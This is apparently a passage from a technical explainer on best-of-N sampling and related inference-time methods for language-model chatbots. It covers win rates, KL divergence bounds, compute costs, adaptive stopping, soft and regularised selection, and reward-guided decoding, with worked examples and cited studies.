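The same reasoning shows that the best of M candidates beats the best of N others with probability M/(M + N). Best-of-3,840 should therefore beat best-of-120, which uses 32 times fewer candidates, 97% of the time on the proxy reward. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the two. It preferred the reply from the larger pool 76% of the time when Mistral-7B wrote the candidates and 59% with Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions and is the most like a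 finished chatbot, the figure was only 53%, close to the 50% expected if the extra candidates made no difference.

A win rate doesn't measure how large the improvement is. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N candidates scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. These figures come from averaging x over the distribution of the maximum, whose density is N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1), where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. Going from four candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations for 12 more draws, and going to 64 adds another 0.57 for 48 more.

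The four driving-test candidates had an average reward of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The formula predicts a top score of about 2.3 for four candidates and 2.8 for 16. The actual top score among the four was candidate D's 2.3.

Real scores are only roughly normal. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) plotted them for several combinations of language model and reward model, and found mostly smooth distributions that could be skewed. When the long tail is on the low side, the model occasionally writes terrible replies but few outstanding ones, so extra draws gain less than the formula predicts.

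Developers can measure the curve for their own chatbot from one large set of scored replies, as Frick and colleagues did for true quality. The calculation, which OpenAI describes, averages the best reward over every possible smaller pool. The driving-test candidates form six possible pairs. D is the best in three, C in two and B in one, so best-of-2 has an expected reward of 2.03. Raising N gains little once the curve flattens. The curve for the true reward may turn down sooner, so N also has to be small enough to avoid reward hacking.

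### How far the selected reply moves from the reference model

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-N sends a particular reply y, assuming that no two replies have the same score:

q(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The system sends y when every candidate scores no higher than y but not all of them score lower.

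One of their examples has three possible replies, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Under best-of-4, they become:

- worst reply: 0.3⁴ = 0.008
- middle reply: 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648
- best reply: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344

The best reply now goes out 34% of the time instead of 10%, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.45 nats.

For a real chatbot, nobody can list all the possible replies, so researchers have usually relied on a formula:

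KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula, we give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's replies that score below it. The ranks of ordinary draws are spread evenly over that range. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N × u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio of a reply's probability with selection to its probability without it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected replies, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

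| N | Chance of beating a fresh draw | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | KL formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 60,000 | over 99.99% | about 4.3 | 10.0 |

Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so OpenAI considers best-of-N suitable only for small amounts of optimisation. In its experiments on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

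Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In the three-reply example it gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, while the true value is 0.45. The derivation assumes that every rank belongs to a different reply. Here the middle reply covers the ranks from 0.3 to 0.9, so the formula counts a shift from rank 0.4 to rank 0.8 as a change even though the user receives the same words. As in the two-reply case, the true divergence has a ceiling, here ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. The formula exceeds it at N = 27 and keeps rising.

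The formula's error is tiny when no single reply is likely. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply. If no reply in the driving-test example is more probable than candidate A, whose log-probability is −14, the error at N = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers have most of the probability, the formula gave a value well above the true one when N was about 20.

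### What each extra candidate costs

The number of tokens the language model generates grows in proportion to N, the number of candidates. It needs to process the conversation only once, because all the candidates can share the result. The reward model then scores each candidate in the context of the conversation. If it reprocesses the whole conversation every time, scoring a short reply can take more computation than generating it.

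Memory also limits the number of candidates, because the system stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished candidate. Sun and colleagues could fit 120 complete candidates on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). Beyond that, doubling N required twice as many processors or more time.

Generating the candidates in parallel reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* gives several reasons why larger batches take longer. A batch finishes only when its longest reply does, and the longest of 16 replies tends to be longer than the longest of four. Each extra candidate also slows the others slightly, and on a full server some have to wait in a queue. Best-of-N also prevents a chatbot from showing its reply word by word as it writes, because it has to score all the candidates first. Only live tests, such as those by the chat company Chai, can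 measure how much users mind the wait.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Some candidates are clearly poor after a sentence or two. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hack into a bank account. One reply begins by warning the user never to do this, and another begins to explain how hackers work. The reward model gave the two openings 2.92 and −1.88, and it ranked the complete replies in the same order, at 8.19 and −0.50.

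Their method, speculative rejection, works as follows:

1. Start far more candidates than the processor could finish, sometimes thousands.
2. Generate all of them in parallel until memory is almost full.
3. Score the unfinished replies with the reward model and drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half.
4. Use the freed memory to continue the rest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever memory runs short.
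5. Send the completed reply with the highest score.

In one test with 1,000 replies, a perfectly chosen cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the eventual winner. No system can know that cut-off in advance. With Llama-3-8B generating replies and a Mistral-based reward model scoring them, the practical version used one processor to reach scores that would have required 16 to 32 processors with ordinary best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo rated its replies above those from best-of-120 in 69% of comparisons for Mistral-7B, 74% for Llama-3-8B and 55.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

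The gain was smaller for the instruction-trained model because its replies were shorter and left time for fewer rounds of rejection. Everyday chat would benefit even less, because the method suits long answers better. A 15-token reply to the driving-test message would be finished long before memory ran out. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that scores after 32 to 64 tokens were enough to reject weak attempts at maths problems with little risk, but many chat replies are over by then. Reward models are also trained mostly on complete replies. Candidate B opens with the same stock sympathy as candidate A and is better only because of the question at the end, so early rejection could easily discard it.

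### Giving some messages more candidates

Using the same N for every message wastes draws on the easy ones. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one that the model answers well 95% of the time and one that it answers well 5% of the time. If the system splits 50 draws evenly between them, the expected number of prompts with at least one good answer is 1.72. If it instead makes ten draws for each prompt and gives the other 30 to whichever still has no good answer, the expected number rises to 1.87.

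The full method takes a batch of prompts and divides three-quarters of the total draws equally among them. It fits a smooth curve to each prompt's scores to estimate how much another draw would raise that prompt's best score. It then assigns the remaining draws one by one, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain. With five prompts per batch and an average of 120 draws per prompt, this beat an equal split in at least 76% of batches for every combination of models on one set of prompts, and it was competitive with equal splits that had 20% more draws. The method needs only two rounds of generation, and the calculations take about a tenth of a second.

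The method is poorly suited to live chat because it needs several messages at once, so that draws left over from one can go to another. An older approach, by Damani and colleagues, trains a separate model to predict from the message alone how much the reply would improve with extra draws. Raman and colleagues point out that developers have to retrain this predictor whenever they change the chatbot, the sampling method or the budget.

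### Stopping when the best reply is good enough

A system can also draw candidates one at a time and stop when a good one appears. Economists studied this decision in the 1970s as Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply it to language models. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop at the first reply that reaches a threshold τ. The threshold is the point where the expected gain from one more draw equals the cost of drawing it:

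average of max(score − τ, 0) = cost of one draw

The calculation is simple when each reply's score is its rank between 0 and 1, because the left side is then (1 − τ)²/2. If another draw is worth making only when it raises the expected rank by at least 0.005, τ is 0.9. One draw in ten reaches it, so the system makes ten draws on average, and the reply it sends has an average rank of 0.95. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach the same average. The stopping rule saves nearly half the draws, but the reply moves further from the reference model, by 2.3 nats instead of 2.0. Beirami and colleagues found the same trade-off between the two methods in general.

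In practice the system has to learn the distribution of scores while sampling. After a minimum number of draws, Kalayci and colleagues' method fits a curve to the scores above the median and calculates an optimistic threshold, which allows for better replies that may still turn up. It stops when the best score so far passes the threshold. In tests on 200 prompts, with 960 recorded replies for each combination of models, it matched the quality of a fixed N with 15% to 35% fewer draws. Given the same average number of draws, it won about 54% of comparisons against a fixed N.

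*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the scores are normally distributed. The system samples three replies, estimates the mean and spread of their scores, and updates both estimates after each further sample. It continues for longer when the scores vary widely, because a much better reply is then more likely to appear. The table shows its results on AlpacaEval 2 with one of the reward models. The win rate is measured against GPT-4's replies.

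| Model that wrote the candidates | Single reply | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-mini | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

The system's win rate was one to three points lower than the 32-draw baseline's, but it used 55% to 88% fewer draws. Part of that reduction probably comes from the choice of baseline, because 32 draws may have been more than the stronger models needed. A fixed best-of-8 would also have used far fewer draws.

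Drawing one reply at a time is slow, since ten draws take roughly ten times as long as one. When Wan and colleagues drew replies in batches of four on a maths test, the process ran 2.3 times as fast as with single draws, but it used 28% more memory and an average of 17.2 draws instead of 15.8.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* allows only two batches. If the best reply in the first batch has rank u, the expected improvement from N more draws is

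N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

Four more draws should raise the best rank by 0.066 if it is currently 0.8, but by only 0.005 if it is 0.95. The system draws a second batch if the expected improvement outweighs the expected delay, which it predicts from the time the first batch took.

In simulations, two-batch sampling matched best-of-40 with 10% less computation when delay was ignored. A system that knew the true ranks would have saved 25%, and one that also drew replies one at a time could have saved almost 49%. When each second of delay counted as much as 100 draws and a large batch took no longer than a small one, there was no saving. With the same weight on delay, the saving was 28% when a batch's delay grew in proportion to its size, because a small first batch then saved time as well as computation. Two-batch sampling is therefore most useful on a crowded server, where larger batches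 take longer.

### The cost of one chat turn

The following figures are invented to show how the costs and delays add up. A conversation is 600 tokens long, and replies average 50 tokens with a standard deviation of 15. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens for both the language model and the reward model, and the language model's output costs $0.40 per million tokens. Both models read the conversation once per turn. The language model writes 50 tokens a second. Reading the conversation takes 0.1 seconds, and so does scoring the whole pool.

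For a million such turns, a chatbot without selection costs $80. Selection adds $60 for the reward model to read the conversations, and each candidate costs $25 to write and score. If length and reward are both roughly normal, the expected-maximum figures apply to both, so the longest of 16 replies averages 50 + 1.77 × 15, or about 77 tokens. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.64, as in the driving-test example.

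| N | Cost per million turns | Wait before the first word | Expected gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| 4 | $220 | 1.5 seconds | 0.66 |
| 16 | $520 | 1.7 seconds | 1.13 |
| 64 | $1,720 | 1.9 seconds | 1.50 |

Most of the extra wait comes from using selection at all, because the user can no longer watch the reply appear. More candidates then add little delay as long as the server has capacity for them. However, each additional point of reward costs about five times as much between 16 and 64 candidates as between four and 16. If the reward model had to process the conversation again for every candidate, best-of-16 would cost $1,420 instead of $520, so sharing that computation across candidates is the first saving to make.

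Adaptive sampling helps this chatbot less. Suppose it draws four candidates and adds 12 more only when the best of the four ranks below 0.8. That happens on 41% of turns, so it draws 8.9 candidates on average, and the replies it sends have the same average rank as those from a fixed best-of-11. The cost falls from $395 to $343 per million turns, but users wait about 3.1 seconds on turns that need the second batch, compared with about 1.7 seconds on every turn with best-of-11. The calculation also assumes that the system knows each reply's true rank, which it can only estimate from four scores. For short replies on a server with spare capacity, a fixed N between four and 16, drawn in one batch, is the better choice.

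## Trading reward score against fluency

To stop best-of-N from sending clumsy replies like D in the driving-test example, developers can select candidates using both their reward scores and how typical they are of the reference model. Every selection rule of this kind gives up some proxy reward, and users gain only if the rule removes more bad replies than good ones.

### How often clumsy replies get through

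Reward models learn mostly from comparisons between fluent replies, so they probably see too little clumsy writing to mark it down reliably.

A small pool of candidates limits how often the reward model can choose a clumsy reply. If the reference model writes clumsily 1% of the time, a pool of four contains a clumsy reply 3.9% of the time, and a pool of 16 does so 14.9% of the time. The final reply would be clumsy that often only if the reward model always ranked a clumsy candidate first. A small pool and a moderate sampling temperature are the simplest protection, and a model that almost never writes badly may not need any other.

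### Adding log-probability to the score

The simplest correction adds a weighted log-probability to the reward:

score = reward + weight × log-probability

The table applies it to the four driving-test candidates.

| Weight | A (stock phrase) | B (asks what happened) | C ("Ugh, again?") | D (gushing) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.30 | D |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | C |
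| 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −1.80 | B |
| 0.2 | −2.00 | −2.10 | −3.10 | −5.90 | A |

A small weight on log-probability is enough to rule out D. D's reward is 0.4 points higher than C's, but its log-probability is 16 lower, so C overtakes it at a weight of 0.4/16, or 0.025. C wins up to a weight of 0.057 and B wins from there up to 0.175. Above that, the system sends A, the stock phrase that Meena's rule would choose. A developer who set the weight a little too high would get blander replies without seeing any obvious fault in them.

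### Why log-probability is a poor measure of fluency

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review evidence that the quality of text rises with its probability under a language model and then falls, with the turning point near the average for human writing. Researchers had long assumed that more probable text was better. Suppose people's replies to messages like the driving-test one had an average log-probability of −2 per word. Candidate A, at −1.3, would be more predictable than normal writing. C would be about right at −2.1, and D would be too surprising at −3.4. The penalised score doesn't reflect this, since it always gives A more credit than C.

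A bigger problem is that a reply's probability can indicate its length far better than its quality. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) examined replies from Mistral 7B on three sets of prompts. The correlation between a reply's probability and its length was between −0.85 and −0.92. The correlations between probability and quality, as measured by a gold reward model (one used in place of human judges in an experiment), were only −0.22, −0.10 and 0.09.

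The effect on selection can be large. If a reply's log-probability averages −1.5 per token, adding a 20-token follow-up question lowers the total by 30. At a weight of 0.05, that lowers the combined score by 1.5 points, more than most follow-up questions could add to the reward.

Meena's developers divided log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes most of this penalty. The follow-up question then lowers the average only if its words are less predictable than the rest of the reply. Dividing by length doesn't help with blandness, and A still has the best average of the four candidates. Length division can also favour long, repetitive replies, because once a reply has repeated a phrase several times, the model often gives the next repetition a high probability.

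### The objective behind the penalty

Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning usually express the trade-off as a single objective. As before, p is the reference model's distribution of replies and q is the one users receive. The aim is to choose q to maximise

(average reward under q) − β × KL(q, p)

where KL(q, p) is the KL divergence of q from p. The constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, in points of reward per nat. The best distribution is

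q*(y) = p(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of reply y and Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This solution keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

To see why nothing does better, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it:

r(y) = β × ln( q*(y)/p(y) ) + β × ln Z

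Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(q, q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* gives the maximum.

Beirami and colleagues' model has two equally likely replies, which score 1 and 0. The solution with β = 1 sends the better reply 73% of the time. Best-of-2 sends it 75% of the time, which matches the solution with β = 0.91, and best-of-4 matches the solution with β = 0.37.

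Tan and colleagues derive a general trade-off from the same formula. Its logarithm is

ln q*(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

In a large collection of replies drawn from q*, the average of ln q*(y) is close to a constant, so the sum of the average log-probability under the reference model and the average reward divided by β is also roughly constant. With β = 0.1, a collection whose average reward is one point higher than another's will have an average log-probability about 10 lower. The researchers found this trade-off in openly available chatbots trained on human feedback, and showed that developers can choose a point on it with sampling settings such as top-p. The trade-off applies to averages over many replies. The relationship can be different among individual replies, so the trade-off is not a reason to think that a particular improbable reply is good or bad.

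### How close best-of-N comes to the ideal

Best-of-N produces the same kind of distribution without using β or calculating any probabilities. When repeated replies are rare, it multiplies the probability of a reply with rank u by N × u^(N−1). Since u^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) × ln u), this is the exact solution to the objective when the reward is ln u and β is 1/(N−1). Best-of-N therefore makes the ideal trade-off between fluency and the logarithm of a reply's rank, rather than the reward itself.

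Ranks are nearly all that matters to a developer who wants a high win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate any method can reach at a given divergence. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats and beats a fresh draw 66.7% of the time, while the paper's formula gives a maximum of 67.6% at that divergence. The gap is largest at N = 2, so best-of-N is always within one percentage point of the optimum. In this result, a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one, and the reward model's ranking is assumed to be correct.

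Best-of-N can fall well short when the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible replies:

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Sent by best-of-4 | Sent by the ideal solution at the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 75% | 0.016 | 32% | 47% |
| Middle | 20% | 0.164 | 50% | 19% |
| Best | 5% | 0.820 | 19% | 34% |

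The formulas above give the last two columns. Both distributions are 0.42 nats from the reference model, but the average reward is 0.32 for the ideal one and 0.24 for best-of-4. Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from making the middle reply more likely, though that reply is only slightly better than the worst. No rule for choosing among four draws could match the ideal, because only 19% of pools contain the best reply. In this example, best-of-N needs around 50 candidates to come close to the ideal.

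### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N uses a larger pool but selects from it less strictly. It draws N candidates as before, then picks one at random with probability

P(candidate i) = exp(rᵢ/β) / ( exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_N/β) )

Here β is a second temperature, separate from the one that controls token sampling. Near zero, it gives ordinary best-of-N, and when it is very high, every candidate has the same chance. These are the probabilities for the driving-test replies:

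| Selection temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 12% | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 16% | 23% | 28% | 34% |

The formula contains no log-probabilities because the sampling has already accounted for them, as probable replies appear in more pools. If β stays fixed while N grows, the distribution of the replies sent approaches q*. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining divergence is at most

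sinh²( 1/(2β) ) / N

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At a temperature of 0.5, 14 candidates are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. At 0.1, the guarantee requires about 55,000, so soft best-of-N can approximate only a fairly gentle preference for reward at an affordable N.

Soft selection doesn't account for D's clumsiness. If D is in the pool, it is still the reply most likely to be sent, and at a temperature of 0.5 the other three have a combined chance of only 41%. The average reward falls from 2.3 to 2.06. In some conversations, the system will also send a stock phrase when a much better reply was available.

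Soft selection is meant to hedge against errors in the reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the expected reward, so that the choice doesn't depend entirely on one doubtful score. They tested it with OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on prompts from a dataset for finding safety weaknesses, using pools of up to 256 candidates. A language model judged how harmless the chosen replies were.

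With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N did worse as the pool of candidates grew large. Soft selection reduced this decline, but the normalised harmlessness scores stayed within about 0.03 of 0.5 at every temperature. With a strong reward model, they rose above 0.8, so improving the reward model helped far more than softening the selection.

### Regularised best-of-N with a KL penalty

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, apply the KL objective directly to each candidate. They imagine a system that always sends the same reply y to a given message. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1 × ln(1/p(y)), or −ln p(y), so the objective becomes

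reward + β × ln p(y)

This is the penalised score from earlier, with β as the weight. A weight of zero gives best-of-N. With an infinite weight, the chatbot sends the most probable candidate, as Meena would have done without dividing by length.

The penalised score and soft best-of-N come from the same objective but choose replies differently. Soft best-of-N draws a reply from an approximation to q*, while the penalised score picks the candidate with the highest probability under q*. The most probable text is often poor, as beam search's replies to the ocean question showed. The penalty also exaggerates how far selection shifts the chatbot's replies. It counts D as a divergence of 41 nats, although best-of-4 shifts the distribution of replies by at most 0.64 nats.

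In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests, the KL penalty clearly beat best-of-N when Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote the replies and either of two reward models scored them. In their other tests it did about as well as best-of-N, and the results were sensitive to the penalty's weight. The method also requires the probability of each reply, which a developer using another company's model may not be able to get.

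### Favouring replies that resemble the rest

The same paper proposes replacing KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved between replies by how much those replies differ, then add up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "Yes I will do it" to "Yes I'll do it" therefore adds little to the distance, whereas KL divergence doesn't account for the similarity between the two replies.

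The cost of moving between two replies is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For a system that always sends y, all the probability starts on y and has to spread over the N candidates, which stand in for everything the reference model might write. The distance is therefore y's average cost to the candidates, and the rule sends the one with the highest value of

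reward − β × average of (1 − similarity to each candidate)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique from speech recognition and machine translation, also samples several outputs and picks the one most similar on average to all of them. A follow-up by Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, proves that this is the same as picking the output with the smallest Wasserstein distance. They therefore write the rule as

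reward + β × average similarity

The two versions always choose the same candidate, because their scores differ only by the constant β. If C's average similarity to the pool were 0.2 higher than D's, C would overcome D's lead of 0.4 once β passed 2. The system needs no probabilities and has to embed each candidate only once. If the embeddings all have length one, a candidate's average similarity is the dot product of its embedding with the mean embedding of the pool.

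This rule measures how typical a reply's meaning is, not its fluency. Jinnai and colleagues found that replies farther from the centre of the pool had lower average similarity, with a correlation of −0.85 when distance was measured along the ten main directions of variation. Average similarity correlated only weakly with log-probability. A gushing reply that says much the same as the others might therefore escape the penalty, while the only candidate with a useful suggestion might be penalized. If most candidates compare time to a river, the rule makes a reply with a different metaphor less likely to be chosen.

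### What the penalties achieved in tests

Ichihara and colleagues compared these rules on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They generated 128 replies to each prompt with Mistral 7B and scored them with each of five reward models in turn. They tuned the weights on 1,000 separate prompts per dataset, then used a gold reward model to compare each rule's choices with those of best-of-N. The table gives win rates on the harmlessness prompts for four of the scorers, from weakest to strongest. The second row shows how well each scorer's ranking agreed with the gold model's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

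| Selection rule | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rank correlation with the gold model* | *0.09* | *0.14* | *0.37* | *0.60* |
| Random reply | 52.7% | 46.3% | 26.7% | 7.1% |
| Similarity alone | 57.4% | 50.7% | 40.8% | 14.8% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 46.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% | 47.4% |
| Reward with Wasserstein penalty | 62.2% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Reward with penalty for short replies | 54.8% | 54.2% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

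The Wasserstein penalty helped most where the scorer was nearly useless. With SHP-Large, a random reply beat best-of-N's choice more often than not, so almost any move back towards typical replies was an improvement. The benefit had disappeared by the time the scorer's correlation with the standard that matters reached 0.60. On the other two sets of prompts, the penalty's win rates were between 49.0% and 52.5%, little different from using no penalty. Jinnai and colleagues likewise conclude that the method helps when the scorer correlates weakly with that standard.

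The KL penalty did not beat best-of-N in any of the 15 combinations of scorer and dataset. The best weight in tuning was always 0.0001, the smallest tested, and even that was sometimes too large. With SHP-Large on the general instructions, the KL penalty won 26.4% of comparisons, fewer than the 30.3% won by a random reply. One probable reason is that log-probabilities vary widely among long replies. Jinnai and colleagues report that the divergence for 128 replies to one question about Broadway actors ranged from 627 to 5,870. At a weight of 0.0001, the penalty differs by about half a point across that range, enough to outweigh the reward if a scorer gives all the replies similar scores.

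Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomised KL rule, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Sampling the candidates already accounts for the reference probability p(y), so this rule counts it twice. On the general instructions, the rule did worse than a random reply with three of the five scorers. This result is not evidence against soft best-of-N, which leaves out the factor p(y).

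The penalty for short replies subtracts β divided by the reply's length. It favours longer replies, whereas log-probability favours shorter ones, yet its win rates across all 15 combinations ranged from 49.9% to 54.8%. The gold model may have given longer replies higher scores, as reward models often do. People chatting about a failed driving test might not prefer longer replies, and none of these comparisons used human judges.

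The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so developers can't copy it from one system to another. For the similarity rule, Jinnai and colleagues chose weights between 0.05 and 2 for two scorers and 20 for a third. The rule beat best-of-N even when they set the weight with as few as ten prompts, but they had a gold model to tune against. Human ratings are noisier, so a live chatbot would need many more prompts.

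### Side effects that KL divergence misses

Gui and colleagues tracked the length of replies to test whether a low KL divergence means that only the target quality has changed. Their chatbot was Pythia-2.8b, fine-tuned on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and they repeated the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared best-of-8 with models trained directly on preferences and with a model trained to imitate best-of-8. The same reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results, so the experiment measured side effects and not true quality.

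Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in length. DPO and IPO, two common methods of training on preferences, could reach similar win rates, but their replies became almost twice as long. Users would notice the extra length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect it. When a user asked for a list of dirty words, the model that imitated best-of-8 wrote one short refusal. The IPO model with a similar win rate wrote several sentences about offensive language and ended with "I hope this was helpful!"

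Best-of-N has a structural advantage because it multiplies the probabilities of all replies with the same reward by the same factor. Length, tone or topic can therefore shift only to the extent that it correlates with the reward. If the reward model favours long replies, best-of-N will still lengthen them. KL divergence has an exact formula, but for a trained model researchers have to estimate it from a limited sample of replies, which makes it less reliable. Gui and colleagues warn that training against such an estimate can exploit its errors. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it never calculates the divergence.

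### When a penalty is worth using

A penalty is most useful when the reward model is weak or the reference model often writes badly, as a small model may at a high temperature. Similarity has worked better as a penalty, but nearly all of its gains came with reward models that a developer should replace anyway. With a good reward model and a fluent chatbot, most low-probability candidates are just long or unusual, so a penalty removes the jokes, specific details and follow-up questions that the developer sampled several candidates to find.

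If the only concern is an occasional garbled or gushing reply, a cut-off is likely to do less harm than a fluency weight. The system could discard any candidate whose average log-probability per token is far below normal, then rank the rest by reward alone. In the driving-test example, a cut-off of −3 per word would remove D and leave C as the winner, without giving A any credit for being a stock phrase. Any cut-off between −3.4 and −2.1 gives the same result, whereas a weight of 0.05 picks C but a slightly larger one doesn't. The experiments above did not test this rule, so a developer would have to check it on real candidates.

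The check needs few human judgments, because two selection rules usually pick the same reply for most messages. Developers can run both rules on the same pools of candidates and show judges only the pairs of replies where the choices differ. If judges prefer the reply chosen without the penalty in most of those pairs, the penalty is discarding good replies.

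## Using the reward model while the reply is being written

Every selection rule so far chooses among complete replies, so it can't join the opening of one candidate to the ending of another. In the driving-test example, a reply with C's opening ("Ugh, again? That stings.") and B's offer to talk might be better than either. Best-of-N can send that reply only if the reference model writes all of it as one candidate. Other methods use the scorer to steer a reply as the model writes it, or to revise or partly rewrite a draft.

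### Guiding each token

Guided decoding makes a token more likely if it seems to lead to a better reply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule:

score of a token = ln(its probability) + w × estimated reward of the reply so far, including that token

The program either takes the token with the highest score or converts the scores back into probabilities and samples one. The second option multiplies each token's probability by exp(w × estimated reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The weight w corresponds to 1/β in the reward-tilted distribution, but the program applies it at every token. The table shows this calculation for the three possible openings of a reply, using invented reward estimates.

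| Opening | Estimated reward | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh" | 1.2 | 60% | 54% | 19% |
| "I'm" | 1.3 | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| "Ugh" | 1.8 | 10% | 16% | 65% |

At a weight of 5, the estimates largely override the language model.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, used this rule to make dialogue less bland. Their reward measured how well a second model could predict the user's message from the reply. "I don't know" could answer almost any message, so it makes the message hard to predict and earns a low reward. The measure needs a complete reply, so they trained models to estimate it from an unfinished one.

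In one of their samples, plain beam search answered the message "it's an 8 symbol address" with "i don't know where it came from". With a weight of 1, the reply was more specific: "i don't know the exact address". With a weight of 5, it was "it's a very old house in paris", which has nothing to do with the message.

Guided replies fooled a classifier trained to detect machine-written text 6.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% when the same measure was used only to rerank finished replies. The gap was wider for replies of more than eight tokens (4.2% against 2.9%) than for shorter ones (9.9% against 9.3%). However, the finished replies came from beam search, so the candidates were often near-duplicates, like those Meena's beam search gave for the ocean question.

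Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied the rule with an ordinary reward model. At each step:

1. The language model lists its k most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the conversation and the reply so far with each of those tokens added.
3. The program adds w times this reward to the language model's own score for the token, and appends the token with the highest total.

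They tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with k = 10 and w = 1.5. The average reward was 20% higher than when the program always took the most probable token, and GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good in 64% of comparisons. Against ordinary random sampling, the guided reply was rated at least as good in only about 55%. That figure includes ties, so the improvement over a normal chatbot was probably small. Setting the weight w too high made replies less relevant to the message and eventually lowered even the reward.

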